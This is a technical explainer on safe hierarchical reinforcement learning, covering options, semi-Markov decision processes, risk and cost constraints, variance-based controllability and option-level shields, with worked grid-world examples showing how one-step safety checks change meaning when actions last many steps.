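# Safety in hierarchical reinforcement learning: judging agents whose actions last many steps

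## Options, one-step actions and the usual meanings of safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that gives it a numerical reward. In the standard form, the agent chooses an action at every time step. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a higher level, at which the agent can choose a whole course of action, such as walking to a door, and follow it for many steps before choosing again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, lists the benefits designers hope for: better exploration, easier tracing of late results to the decisions that caused them, skills that carry over between tasks, and behaviour that a person can follow. But an agent that commits to many steps at once has fewer chances to change course, and most safety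 methods assume a choice at every step.

### A small navigation task

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the now standard framework with a task small enough to follow by hand. The agent moves on a grid of four rooms connected by single hallway cells. Its *state* is the cell it stands in. In every state it can choose to move up, down, left or right. These are *primitive actions*, meaning that each lasts one time step. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, but it stays put if a wall is in the way. Reaching the goal cell gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero.

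A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return*, used to compare policies, is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. Sutton and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a goal reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35 of its full amount. The expected return from a state is its *value*, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states form a *Markov decision process* if what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

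The agent starts with poor estimates of Q and corrects them as it moves. The correction rests on the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value predicted for a state and the value suggested by the next reward and next state. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, write it as

δ = R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)

where S′ and A′ are the next state and action. Say the agent had predicted 0.5, received no reward, and landed where its estimate is 0.8. Then δ = 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the agent raises its old estimate by a fraction of that, for example an eighth.

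Nothing in the original task can go badly wrong, so suppose that one cell is an open stairwell and falling in ends the episode. The stairwell is an *error state*, a state the designer wants the agent to enter rarely or never. An agent walking right along the row just below the stairwell has a 1/9 chance of slipping up into it from the cell directly underneath.

### What an option is

Sutton and colleagues define an *option* as a course of action that lasts one or more steps and has three components. The *initiation set* contains the states in which the option may start. The *intra-option policy* selects primitive actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state. A primitive action also fits this definition, as an option that always ends after one step.

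The agent has eight options, two for each room, and each takes it to one of the two hallways leading out of that room. For example, the option that leads to the right-hand hallway of the upper left room has an initiation set made up of every cell in the room plus the room's other hallway. Its intra-option policy follows a shortest path to the target hallway while keeping the chance of accidentally entering the other hallway low. Its termination probability is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside, including the hallways.

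In one possible run of this option, the agent starts in the room, where two hallway options are available. Its higher-level rule, the *policy over options*, picks the one for the right-hand hallway. The intra-option policy chooses "right", but the agent slips and ends up one cell higher. The termination probability there is 0, so the option continues and the intra-option policy chooses again based on the new cell. This repeats until the agent reaches the hallway on the fifth step. The termination probability there is 1, so the option ends and the policy over options makes its second decision.

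This way of running options is called *call-and-return*. The upper level calls an option and gets control back only when the option ends. The option responded to the slip because its policy reads the state at every step, but the agent did not reconsider during those five steps whether to keep heading for that hallway. If the shortest path runs below the stairwell, the agent takes the 1/9 chance of falling without any further decision by the policy over options. Designers can also let the upper level interrupt a running option, but call-and-return is the basic case.

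Some designs need an option to terminate after a limited time. A rule such as "stop after ten steps" requires counting steps, so termination no longer depends on the present state alone. Klissarov and colleagues mention that a constant termination probability of 1/10 at each step gives the same expected duration without a counter. Unlike the counter, however, it does not guarantee that the option stops within ten steps, which matters for safety. The option is still running after ten steps about 35% of the time.

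### The problem the upper level faces

From the upper level's point of view, decisions arrive at irregular intervals. Sutton and colleagues showed that any Markov decision process, together with a fixed set of options each run to its end, forms a *semi-Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which the time between one decision and the next can vary. Each pair of state and option has an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over where the option ends and how many steps it takes. Those quantities are enough for planning and learning. The usual learning rule, Q-learning, becomes

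Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where o is the option, k the number of steps it took, r the discounted reward collected on the way, s′ the state in which it ended, α the step size, and the maximum runs over the options o′ that may start in s′. The cells in between are absent from the rule. Whatever happened there counts only as far as it changed the reward, the end state or the duration.

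This compression speeds up planning. With the goal in a hallway, planning with the hallway options produced a complete and optimal policy after two sweeps over the grid. Planning with primitive actions extended the region of correct values by one cell per sweep, so after two sweeps most cells still had their starting value of zero. Sutton and colleagues also put the goal in the middle of a room, which none of the hallway options is designed to reach. An agent restricted to those options could do no better than run back and forth between hallways until it stumbled on the goal. Options can therefore exclude good behaviour, even though they can also speed up the search for it. Adding the primitive actions back solved the problem in this task.

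In the same cell, one hallway option may step left and another right, so the agent's next primitive action depends on the option in progress as well as on the state. Someone monitoring the agent who sees only the grid therefore cannot work out what it will do next, even if they know every option's policy.

In a close relative of the options framework, the upper level chooses a *subgoal*, a target state for the lower level to reach, instead of picking from a fixed set of options. A single lower-level policy takes the subgoal as an extra input. Klissarov and colleagues treat each possible subgoal as a label for one option, with the subgoal determining the option's policy and sometimes its termination condition.

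### Four meanings of safety for one-step actions

Researchers had settled on several meanings of safety for agents that act one step at a time before many of them asked what became of those meanings under options, where some fail and others change their sense. (In the older hierarchical literature "safe abstraction" means abstraction that loses no optimality, which is a different matter.)

**A bounded probability of entering an error state.** Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, an article that first appeared in 2005, define the risk of a state x under a policy as the probability that a run from x ever reaches the set Φ of error states, and they require

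ρ(x) = P(the run enters Φ | it starts in x) ≤ ω

for a threshold ω that the user picks. Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure rises too far. A designer could attach a large negative reward to the explosion, and the agent would tend to avoid it, but the designer would still not know how likely an explosion remained. It also seemed wrong to them to enter human lives in the same account as the plant's yield.

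They tested the idea on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges, a 21% chance of slipping at each move, and a risk threshold of ω = 0.13. The policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46 and left two cells above the threshold. The policy that minimised risk brought every cell outside the error states below the threshold, and its value was 0.442, only about 4% lower. Their algorithm looks for a policy between these two. It starts from the cautious policy and raises the weight on reward step by step until some state's risk crosses ω.

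Risk in this sense can be written as an expected cost. If a run has a cost of 1 when it reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of reaching an error state, provided the cost is not discounted. Geibel and Wysotzki also consider a discounted version, which makes learning more stable, but they point out that it underestimates the true risk. The underestimate is larger when the error state is further away, which is a drawback for agents that commit to actions lasting many steps.

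**A bounded expected safety cost.** The *constrained Markov decision process* generalises the charge. Each step carries a *safety cost*, a number charged for unsafe steps and kept apart from the reward, and the agent must maximise reward within a *cost budget* d:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this undiscounted form, summing over one episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats the model as the foundation of the field and allows several costs, each with its own limit. The model is appealing partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so existing learning algorithms need little change.

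The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expected cost. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the guarantee is only statistical, because the constraint keeps the average down over many episodes but forbids no single *violation*, meaning one primitive step on which a stated safety rule is broken. With a budget of one unsafe step per episode, an agent that takes no unsafe steps in 99 episodes and 100 in the hundredth is within its limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes stricter versions, in which the total cost must stay within budget on every run with probability 1, or the cost of each step must stay under a limit.

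They also give the inequality that connects a budget with the probability of an accident:

P(the run enters an unsafe state) ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

An agent whose expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.1 therefore has at most a 10% chance of entering an unsafe state. The converse does not hold when the agent can stay in unsafe states for many steps. If it enters an unsafe state in one episode out of ten and stays unsafe for 50 steps, the probability of entering is 0.1 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 5. A budget on expected unsafe steps can limit the probability of an accident, but it may make the agent more cautious than necessary.

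**Low variance of return.** On this view a safe agent is a predictable one. Either the designer caps the variance of the return R, or subtracts it from the objective with a weight k:

maximise E(R) − k Var(R)

Wachi and colleagues note that measuring risk by the variance of returns suits finance, where an investor weighs expected profit against its spread. Jain and colleagues use a related measure for options, based on the temporal-difference error. The variance of returns can miss physical hazards, because it reflects a danger only if that danger affects the reward. In an example from Geibel and Wysotzki, an agent controls the outflow of a tank whose inflow is random. The reward depends only on how close the outflow stays to a target of 0.8, while the danger is that the tank level leaves its permitted range. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 ignores the level, yet it earns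 the best possible return on every run, with zero variance. An algorithm that considers only the spread of returns would not reject this controller.

**A shield that filters actions.** A *shield* is a mechanism that blocks, replaces or makes less likely the choices judged unsafe. The other three meanings describe what an acceptable policy looks like, whereas a shield intervenes at the moment of choice. Classical shields work out the consequences of an action from a model of the environment and a precise safety rule. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, describe a softer kind that needs no model of how the environment moves. A set of logical rules yields the probability that each action is safe in the present state, and the shield reweights the policy π accordingly:

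π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

The denominator is the average safety of the actions under the original policy, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent is again in the cell below the stairwell, with a policy that goes right with probability 0.6, up with 0.2, and left or down with 0.1 each. Going up is safe with probability 1/3 and every other move with probability 8/9. The shield cuts the chance of choosing "up" from 0.2 to about 0.09, which lowers the chance of falling on this step from 22% to 16%. A shield that blocked "up" outright would lower it to 11%. No filter can do better in that cell, because every action carries at least a 1/9 chance of a slip into the stairwell. Avoiding that risk would have required stopping the agent from moving under the stairwell one step earlier, but looking one step ahead gives a shield no basis for blocking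 that move.

### Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy

Each of these criteria can apply either to the policy that the designer finally deploys or to everything the agent does while learning it. Geibel and Wysotzki judged their tank controllers on 1,000 test runs after learning had ended, so their comparison leaves out what happened to the tank during learning. Their method could hardly be judged on that period, because the agent learns about error states from runs, simulated or real, that enter them.

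Jain and colleagues emphasize the learning period and aim to reduce the agent's visits to risky states during it. Ascari and colleagues plot the running total of violations over training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a *cost rate*, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps the agent took in training. At a cost of 1 per violation, a rate of 0.01 over 100,000 steps means 1,000 violations, even if the finished policy causes none. The strictest approaches that Wachi and colleagues review try to satisfy the constraint at every step from the start of training, with planetary exploration and medical treatment in mind.

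Safety during training does not guarantee a safe final policy, or vice versa. An agent may crash a simulated robot thousands of times and still learn a careful policy. Another may train behind a shield with almost no violations but never learn to avoid the hazard itself, so it becomes unsafe when the shield is removed. Safety during training matters more for a real robot, which a fall down a stairwell may destroy, than in simulation, where the same fall only wastes some computing time.

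## Which one-step safety checks still work when an action lasts many steps

A safety check still works with options if it is based on everything that happens during a run, such as a check on the total safety cost or on the probability of ever reaching an error state. A check that applies to one decision at a time changes its meaning, because a decision that used to cover one step may now cover twenty.

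### An agent with options is also a step-by-step agent

Options arguably change nothing, because the agent still takes one primitive action per time step whatever the upper level chooses, and a step-by-step rule describes those actions completely. Sutton and colleagues call this rule the *flat policy* and define the value of a policy over options as the value of its flat policy. The flat policy usually depends on more than the current state, but it becomes an ordinary policy if the designer treats the state and the running option together as the state.

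*DAC* (Zhang and Whiteson, 2019) formalizes this idea by rewriting the options framework as two ordinary Markov decision processes. In the upper process, the agent chooses an option at every step, given the current state and the previous step's option, and keeping the old option counts as a choice. In the lower process, it chooses a primitive action, given the current state and the running option. Zhang and Whiteson proved that every run of the original agent corresponds to exactly one run in each process, with the same probability and return. They wanted to train options with existing algorithms. Their proof concerns rewards, but the result also holds for total safety cost.

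It also holds for the probability of reaching an error state, which becomes a function of the state s and the running option o:

ρ(s, o) = Σ π_o(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) u(s′, o)

The sum runs over the actions a and the next states s′, and π_o is the intra-option policy. If s′ is an error state, u is 1. If the episode ends safely in s′, u is 0. In all other cases

u(s′, o) = [1 − β_o(s′)] ρ(s′, o) + β_o(s′) Σ μ(o′ | s′) ρ(s′, o′)

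where β_o(s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′ and μ is the policy over options. The left-hand term covers the case in which the option continues, and the right-hand term the case in which it ends and the agent picks another.

In the four-room task, suppose the agent stands one cell to the left of the cell below the stairwell. If the running option heads right, the agent reaches the cell below the stairwell with probability 2/3 and then slips upward with probability 1/9, so its chance of falling by this route within two steps is 7.4%. If the running option heads left, the agent must slip twice, and the chance is 1.2%. A designer who wants to keep the risk below a threshold therefore has to check every pair of state and option, because a single figure for the cell would average these two risks.

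The objection holds for anything that depends only on which states the agent visits and what it does there, but not for checks that depend on when the agent makes decisions. In Zhang and Whiteson's upper process, the agent formally chooses an option at every step, but wherever the termination probability is 0, it keeps the running option with probability 1. The rewriting preserves the probability of each run without giving the agent any more real choices. A threshold applied to each choice, a penalty for each choice, or a safety argument that relies on the agent choosing again after a surprise can therefore give different results under options.

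The equivalence is also of little use to a designer who cannot see inside the options. Sutton and colleagues observe that the older semi-Markov theory treated long actions as "indivisible and unknown units". A designer who buys a trained skill from a supplier, or logs data only when an option ends, must treat options in much the same way and so cannot compute the risk from the formula above.

### Small risks accumulate

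Take a designer who allows any action that is at least 95% safe, and an option of 20 steps, each of which is 99% safe. Every step passes the check with room to spare. If the failures are independent, the *safe-completion probability*, meaning the chance that the option runs to its end without a violation, is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

and the option as a whole fails the same 95% threshold by a wide margin. A five-step option with the same risk per step would just pass, at 95.1%, and a six-step option would fail. For the 20-step option to pass, each step would have to be about 99.74% safe.

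Ascari and colleagues use the general form of this calculation. They define the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ Π P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation averages over the possible paths and durations of the option. For a one-step option, the formula reduces to the ordinary single-action check. The product equals the probability of a safe run if, given the path, the safety of each step is independent of the others. Without that assumption, the option's safety can differ from 82% even when each step is 99% safe. If 1% of runs begin with a faulty sensor that makes every step unsafe, and all other runs are safe, the whole option is 99% safe. If no run has more than one failure, the option is only 80% safe.

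An agent without options that takes the same 20 steps faces the same 18% risk, so options do not cause the risk to accumulate. But that agent is checked at each step and can change course at any of them, whereas the agent with options commits to the whole 18% in one decision. If a designer applies the 95% threshold to options instead of actions, the threshold becomes much stricter per step. If the designer keeps it on actions, it sets no limit on the risk of an option.

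In an experiment by Ascari and colleagues, a shield that judged whole options led to 75% fewer violations during training than a shield that judged single moves, and to 98% fewer when the agent had learned its safety estimates beforehand. The simulated car drove on a 23 × 23 grid and, with probability 0.3 at each step, repeated its last move instead of making the one it had chosen. A move towards pedestrians could therefore pass a check on the next cell and still leave the car unable to turn away in time. The option-level shield may not account for the whole reduction, because the agent using it also chose among options, while the other agent chose among single moves.

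### Dangerous states can disappear between decisions

Suppose two options both lead from the left hallway of a room to the right hallway in six steps, and neither earns any reward on the way. One keeps to the wall, while the other crosses a cell with a live cable, which may damage the robot but does not stop it. The upper level's learning rule receives the same reward, end state and duration for both options. If the best value available at the right hallway is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the rule moves the estimate for both options towards 0.9⁶ × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. After enough runs, the two estimates are about equal, so they give the policy over options no basis for favouring the safe one.

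More training will not help, because the information is missing from the model. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), for example, the upper level's transition function gives only the probability that an option ends in each state, so it leaves out the cable cell unless the option stops there.

The problem arises only in error states that the agent can leave. A fall down the stairwell ends the episode, so it changes the option's end state and the reward still to come. Ascari and colleagues end each episode at the first violation, so their tasks cannot contain this problem, though they note that a car may bump into another and drive on. Testing only on tasks that end at the first violation will not show whether the upper level can recognise a dangerous route.

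One remedy is to record each option's total safety cost next to its reward. If stepping on the cable has a cost of 1, the two routes get different totals, and a cost budget can rule out the dangerous one. But the total doesn't show how the cost is spread across steps, since one step with a cost of 1 gives the same total as ten steps with a cost of 0.1. If the designer cares about the worst moment, the upper level also needs the highest cost of any single step. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) limits this maximum over a run, for agents without options.

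Even a danger that affects the reward may not change its average. Jain and colleagues added frozen, slippery cells to a four-room grid. Entering an ordinary cell gives a reward of 0, and entering a frozen one gives a random reward between −15 and 15 that averages 0. An option that crosses the frozen cells therefore has the same expected reward as an equally long one that goes around them. Variance distinguishes the two options, because each frozen cell entered adds 75 to the variance of the undiscounted return. Variance would not help with the cable, which does not affect the reward.

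The variance of the return over a whole run still works as a safety check for options, because it doesn't depend on how the run's steps are grouped into decisions. But a cap on the variance per decision that was set for single actions would reject long options merely for being long. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, then without discounting, the outcome of a 20-step option has about 20 times the variance of the outcome of one step.

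### Commitment delays correction

Under call-and-return, the delay before the upper level can respond to a surprise does no harm if the intra-option policy handles the surprise well. Klissarov and colleagues give an example where the policy handles it badly. A robot has a ready-made skill for opening doors, but the door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle. The robot keeps repeating the same failed movement, whereas an agent free to choose every movement might find one that works.

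The delay is easy to underestimate if a designer knows only the average length of the options. If every option lasts 20 steps and a hazard appears at a random step, the agent waits 9.5 steps on average before it can choose again. If half the options last 5 steps and half last 35, the average length is still 20, but the agent spends seven eighths of its time in the long ones, so most hazards appear during those. The average wait rises to about 15 steps.

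Committing to an option also changes what it means for a state to be safe. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) count an action as safe if its expected cost is within the limit and every state it may lead to still offers a safe action. They work this out backwards from the last step of the episode. Their definition assumes that the agent is free to take the safe action when it reaches the next state, but an agent in the middle of an option takes whatever action the intra-option policy selects. Each state it may reach must therefore be one where the running option continues safely, or one where that option ends and another safe option can start.

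For example, a delivery robot may be able to stop safely anywhere in a corridor, so every cell offers a safe action and the map marks it as safe. But if the robot's "go to the lift" option never selects "stop", the robot will run into a person who steps out in front of it.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much return an agent loses by finishing each subtask before choosing again. Each step in their grid task gives a reward of −1. An agent trained to finish its subtasks had an expected return of −12. Letting the same agent choose again at every step raised the return to −11, and also training it to act that way raised it to −8. But when they made the agent trained to choose at every step finish its subtasks, its return fell to −14, lower than the first agent's −12.

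They also prove that choosing again at every step never lowers the return if the upper-level policy was optimal for the way of acting it was trained for and the hierarchy either has only two levels or meets a condition on its subtasks. They give a counterexample with more levels. The theorem is about return, so it doesn't show that choosing more often is safe. An agent that does so may find a faster route that passes under the stairwell. The same theorem would apply to cost if the upper level had been trained to minimise cost alone, but designers seldom train an agent that way. The fall to −14 suggests that a designer who tests an agent with one rule for when it may choose again should repeat the safety tests before deploying it with another.

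Letting the upper level interrupt a running option shortens the delay, but the interruption may still come too late. In *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) present a method for robots that plan with options under uncertainty. They point out that an agent that stops an option and replans when a violation is close may already be in a state from which no safe plan exists.

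### Costs per decision and costs per step

When every action lasts one step, an agent makes one decision per step, so its violation rate is the same per step and per decision. The two rates differ when the agent uses options, which can last many steps. Suppose an agent runs five options of 20 steps each in a 100-step episode and commits one violation. Its violation rate is 1% per step but 20% per decision. A second agent that uses only one-step actions and also commits one violation in 100 steps has a rate of 1% by either measure. Comparing the two agents per decision makes the first look twenty times as dangerous, although they did the same harm in the same time.

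Counting violations by decision can also make an agent look safer than it is. If every option that contains a violation counts as 1, an option with twelve unsafe steps counts the same as an option with one, and a limit of 5 for the episode would permit all 100 steps to be unsafe.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this with a double sum. The upper level picks a subgoal every k steps, and the agent must keep

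E[ Σ_τ Σ_t c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

within its budget, where τ numbers the subgoals and t runs over all k steps spent on each. Every primitive step counts once, and changing k changes how often the agent decides but not how the designer measures its cost.

Discounting can also be applied per step or per high-level decision. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) discounts once per decision, which simplifies planning, and states that this only approximates discounting per step. For a safety cost, the difference can be large. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation 20 steps away is weighted by 0.36 if the agent discounts per step, but by 0.90 if the agent reaches it after two decisions and discounts per decision.

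Jamgochian and colleagues discount costs by the step and work out what remains of the budget whenever the agent picks a new option:

remaining budget = (original budget − discounted cost so far) / γᵗ

where t is the number of primitive steps taken so far. Say the original budget is 1, the agent has used 0.4, and 20 steps have passed. With γ = 0.95 the remaining budget is 0.6 / 0.36 ≈ 1.67, more than the agent had at the start. The formula is correct, because future costs count for less when seen from the first step. But it means that a discounted budget becomes more lenient as the episode goes on, and a designer who wants to limit the actual number of unsafe steps should leave the cost undiscounted. Using decisions in place of steps in the formula would give 0.66, so the two conventions differ here by a factor of 2.5.

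### A total limit leaves single steps unprotected

Even with the right unit, a budget for the episode can hide one bad step, just as an average over episodes can hide one bad episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent can stay within an expected budget and produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour. For example, if an episode has a budget of 1 and four steps with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the total is within the budget, but the last step exceeds a per-step limit of 0.25 by 0.75. Zuo and colleagues add up only such excesses, so low costs on three steps cannot offset a high cost on the fourth.

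If costs are never negative, a budget of zero rules out unsafe steps, because an expected total cost of zero means that every step has zero cost with probability one. But *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that designers usually set the budget above zero, which permits some unsafe steps on average. They may have to do this in an environment with random slips, because there may be no policy with an expected total cost of zero.

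*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) therefore limits the cost of every step instead of the total. But risk can still add up over many steps. Both this method and that of Zuo and colleagues limit the *expected* cost of a step, so if each accident has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a step with a 5% chance of an accident is acceptable. Twenty such steps have a total expected cost of 1 and, if the accidents are independent, a 64% chance of at least one accident. A designer of options needs to limit both the cost of each step and the total cost.

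When the upper level decides less often, a limit on each option's total cost allows a larger cost in a single step. Tomashevskiy's method for one-step agents divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action that costs more than this share. With a budget of 5 and 100 steps left, the first action may cost at most 0.05. If the upper level instead picks an option every 20 steps and divides the budget among its five decisions, each option may cost up to 1. An option could then incur that entire cost in a single step, which is 20 times what the per-step check would allow.

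The amount by which an agent exceeds its cost budget also grows with the length of its actions. Suppose each step costs at most 1, the budget is 5, and the agent switches to a cost-free course of action as soon as it can after using up the budget. An agent that chooses at every step exceeds the budget by less than 1. An agent committed to each option for 20 steps can start one with almost no budget left and finish the episode with a total cost of nearly 25. A planner that knows each option's expected cost will account for this on average, but this doesn't limit the total cost of a particular run.

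Checking the primitive actions while an option runs reduces both problems. Adding Tomashevskiy's filter, which checks each action and becomes stricter in dense or changing traffic, cut a driving policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% across four simulators. Those agents chose a new action at every step, so the result does not show how well the filter would work with options. The filter's guarantee holds only if each action's cost is estimated accurately and an acceptable alternative is available at every step.

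If both levels are still learning, the agent also has to divide the budget between them, which creates two tasks that a single-level agent doesn't have. According to *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the upper level must set a cost limit each time it calls the lower level and keep all the calls together within the total budget. The lower level must perform well under whatever limit it receives.

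### What carries over and what does not

Before reusing a one-step check, a designer should find out whether it refers to runs, primitive steps or decisions. Only checks that refer to decisions change their meaning under options.

| One-step notion | Does it carry over? | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever reaching an error state | Yes | Compute it for each pair of state and running option, and include the states an option passes through |
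| Minimum safety probability for each action | Only for single steps | A minimum for the whole option, or a stricter minimum per step that allows for the option's length |
| Expected total cost within a budget | Yes, if every primitive step counts | A cost record for each option, discounting by the step if at all, and a share of the budget for each option |
| Cost limit at every step | Yes, if something checks every primitive step | The highest single-step cost of each option, and a separate limit on the total |
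| Low variance of the return | Yes for whole runs, no for single decisions | An allowance for the option's length, and a separate cost for dangers that do not affect the reward |
| A safe action exists in every state the agent may reach | Only if the agent is free to take it | Proof that the running option continues safely, or ends where another safe option can start |
| Shield on primitive actions | Yes, for immediate dangers | A check on the whole option before it starts, and a way to stop it while a safe alternative remains |
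| Violation rate | Yes per step, no per decision | The number of primitive steps, reported with the number of decisions |

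## Choosing a definition of a safe option

The same option can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another, so a designer has to choose a definition before measuring safety. In the first version of *Safe option-critic*, from 2018, Jain and colleagues wrote that defining an option that avoids error states during learning "still remains an open question". They proposed preferring options with predictable outcomes. Other researchers look for a high chance of finishing without a violation, a low safety cost, or a guarantee that covers every possible run.

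Five invented options for a delivery robot show where the definitions differ. The safety rule is that the robot must not touch anything. A collision puts the robot in an error state and has a safety cost of 100, and a light scrape along a wall has a cost of 1. The reward does not include these costs.

- A touches nothing. Its reward is +10 or −10 with equal probability.
- B collides on every run. Its reward is always 0.
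- C touches nothing in 99% of runs and collides in the other 1%. It always ends in a place where every option the robot could start next leads to a collision.
- D collides once in 100 runs and touches nothing in the rest.
- E scrapes the wall on every run.

The reward of C, D and E is also always 0. The robot can drive on after a collision, and every option except C ends where a harmless option can start. Most designers would accept A and reject B and C. If a collision could injure someone, they would probably also prefer E to D.

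### Low variance of the temporal-difference error

Jain and colleagues define the *controllability* of a state and option as the negative of the variance of the temporal-difference error δ:

C(s, o) = −Var[δ | s, o]

They add it to the expected return and train the agent to maximise

J = E[ Q(s₀, o₀) + ψ C(s₀, o₀) ]

where s₀ and o₀ are the state and option at the start of the episode, and ψ sets how much predictability matters. They allow the error to cover several steps as long as the same option keeps running, so the five options can each get one error for a whole run.

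The error for A is +10 or −10, so its variance is 100 and its controllability is −100. Nothing varies between runs of B, so its controllability is 0, the highest possible value. B is therefore safer than A if we judge by variance alone, even though B always collides and A never touches anything.

Jain and colleagues, however, use variance to supplement the expected return, and a designer can make the reward penalise harm. Suppose the reward falls by 100 for a collision and by 1 for a scrape, and ψ is 0.1, the weight they used in their grid task. Without discounting, A scores 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10, which is better than B's −100. The objective also ranks E above D. Both lose 1 on average, but D's losses have a variance of 99, so D scores −10.9 and E scores −1. C comes last at about −111, because its expected return includes the collision that follows it.

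This ranking depends on the size of the penalty. If a collision reduced the reward by only 5, B would score −5 and rank above A again. Multiplying every reward by 20 also puts B above A, although it leaves the task unchanged. Expected returns grow by a factor of 20 but variances by a factor of 400, so A scores −4,000 and B −2,000. A designer who rescales the reward therefore has to choose ψ again.

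The published formulas for δ differ from the algorithm, and a designer should follow the algorithm, which uses the observed reward and the observed next state in both versions. The 2018 formula uses the average reward and the average value of the next state, so once the value estimates are accurate, δ is zero for every option, including A. The 2021 formula uses the observed reward but still averages over next states, so it leaves out the uncertainty caused by a slip.

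The objective is also limited to the controllability of the first state and option in an episode. If δ covers one step and the value estimates are accurate, a hazard ten steps later adds nothing to the variance at the start. Jain and colleagues suggest extending the controllability term to every state and option in the episode.

### Safe-completion probability

Ascari and colleagues compute the safe-completion probability, the expected product of the per-step safety probabilities, with a recursion:

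P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × ( β_o(s′) + [1 − β_o(s′)] P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

The first factor is the chance that the current step is safe. The bracket covers the rest of the run. It contains the safety of the remaining steps if the option continues in the next state s′, and 1 if the option ends there.

The measure misses C's ending because of that 1. C scores 0.99, the same as D, because the calculation stops when the option ends. The score is the same whether the option leaves the robot in an empty hall or in a place with no safe way out.

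In its defence, a narrow measure is easier to keep up to date. The safe-completion probability does not depend on the policy over options, so a designer can keep using it while the upper level is still learning. The risk ρ(s, o) in the previous section does count the collision after C, but it changes whenever the policy over options changes. A compromise would replace the 1 with the safe-completion probability of the safest option that can start in s′. C would then score 0, and the result would depend on which options exist but not on how often the agent picks each one.

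The measure also doesn't account for how severe a violation is. D scores 0.99, but E scores 0 because it breaks the no-touching rule on every run. If the designer changed the rule to permit scrapes, E would score 1. A single probability works best when all the violations that matter are about equally bad.

Ascari and colleagues assume that no option can run longer than some fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, the recursion may not have a unique solution. If an option never ends and every step is safe, the recursion requires only that the safety now equal the expected safety at the next step, and any constant between 0 and 1 satisfies that. An option that stops with probability 1/10 at each step also has no fixed limit, unless the episode has one.

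### Expected safety cost and the worst cases

Severity enters the calculation if the designer adds up safety costs. The expected cost of an option until it terminates is

E[X | s, o], with X = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}

where X is the total safety cost of one run and T is the number of steps it lasts. D's expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. E's is also 1, so the expected cost cannot separate them. C scores 1 too, because this sum also stops when the option ends.

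There is a good argument for treating D and E as equal. By setting the cost of a collision at 100 and of a scrape at 1, the designer has judged one collision to be as bad as 100 scrapes. A designer who disagrees can raise the cost of a collision to 1,000, which raises D's expected cost to 10. Expected cost is a sensible measure of wear or battery use, where small amounts add up, but a poor one if a single accident could end the project. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must have only a small chance of being stranded on a highway, which a limit on expected cost cannot ensure.

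If the first violation has a cost of 1 and later ones have none, the expected cost is the probability of a violation, as with Geibel and Wysotzki's risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) does this by moving the agent after its first violation into a state it cannot leave, where there is no further cost. The paper also shows that the discounted cost is an average of the probabilities of a violation within each possible number of steps, with shorter periods weighted more heavily. This equals the probability of a violation during an option that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.95, such an option lasts 20 steps on average but may stop at any time, so the discounted cost can be wrong for an option that always runs for exactly 20.

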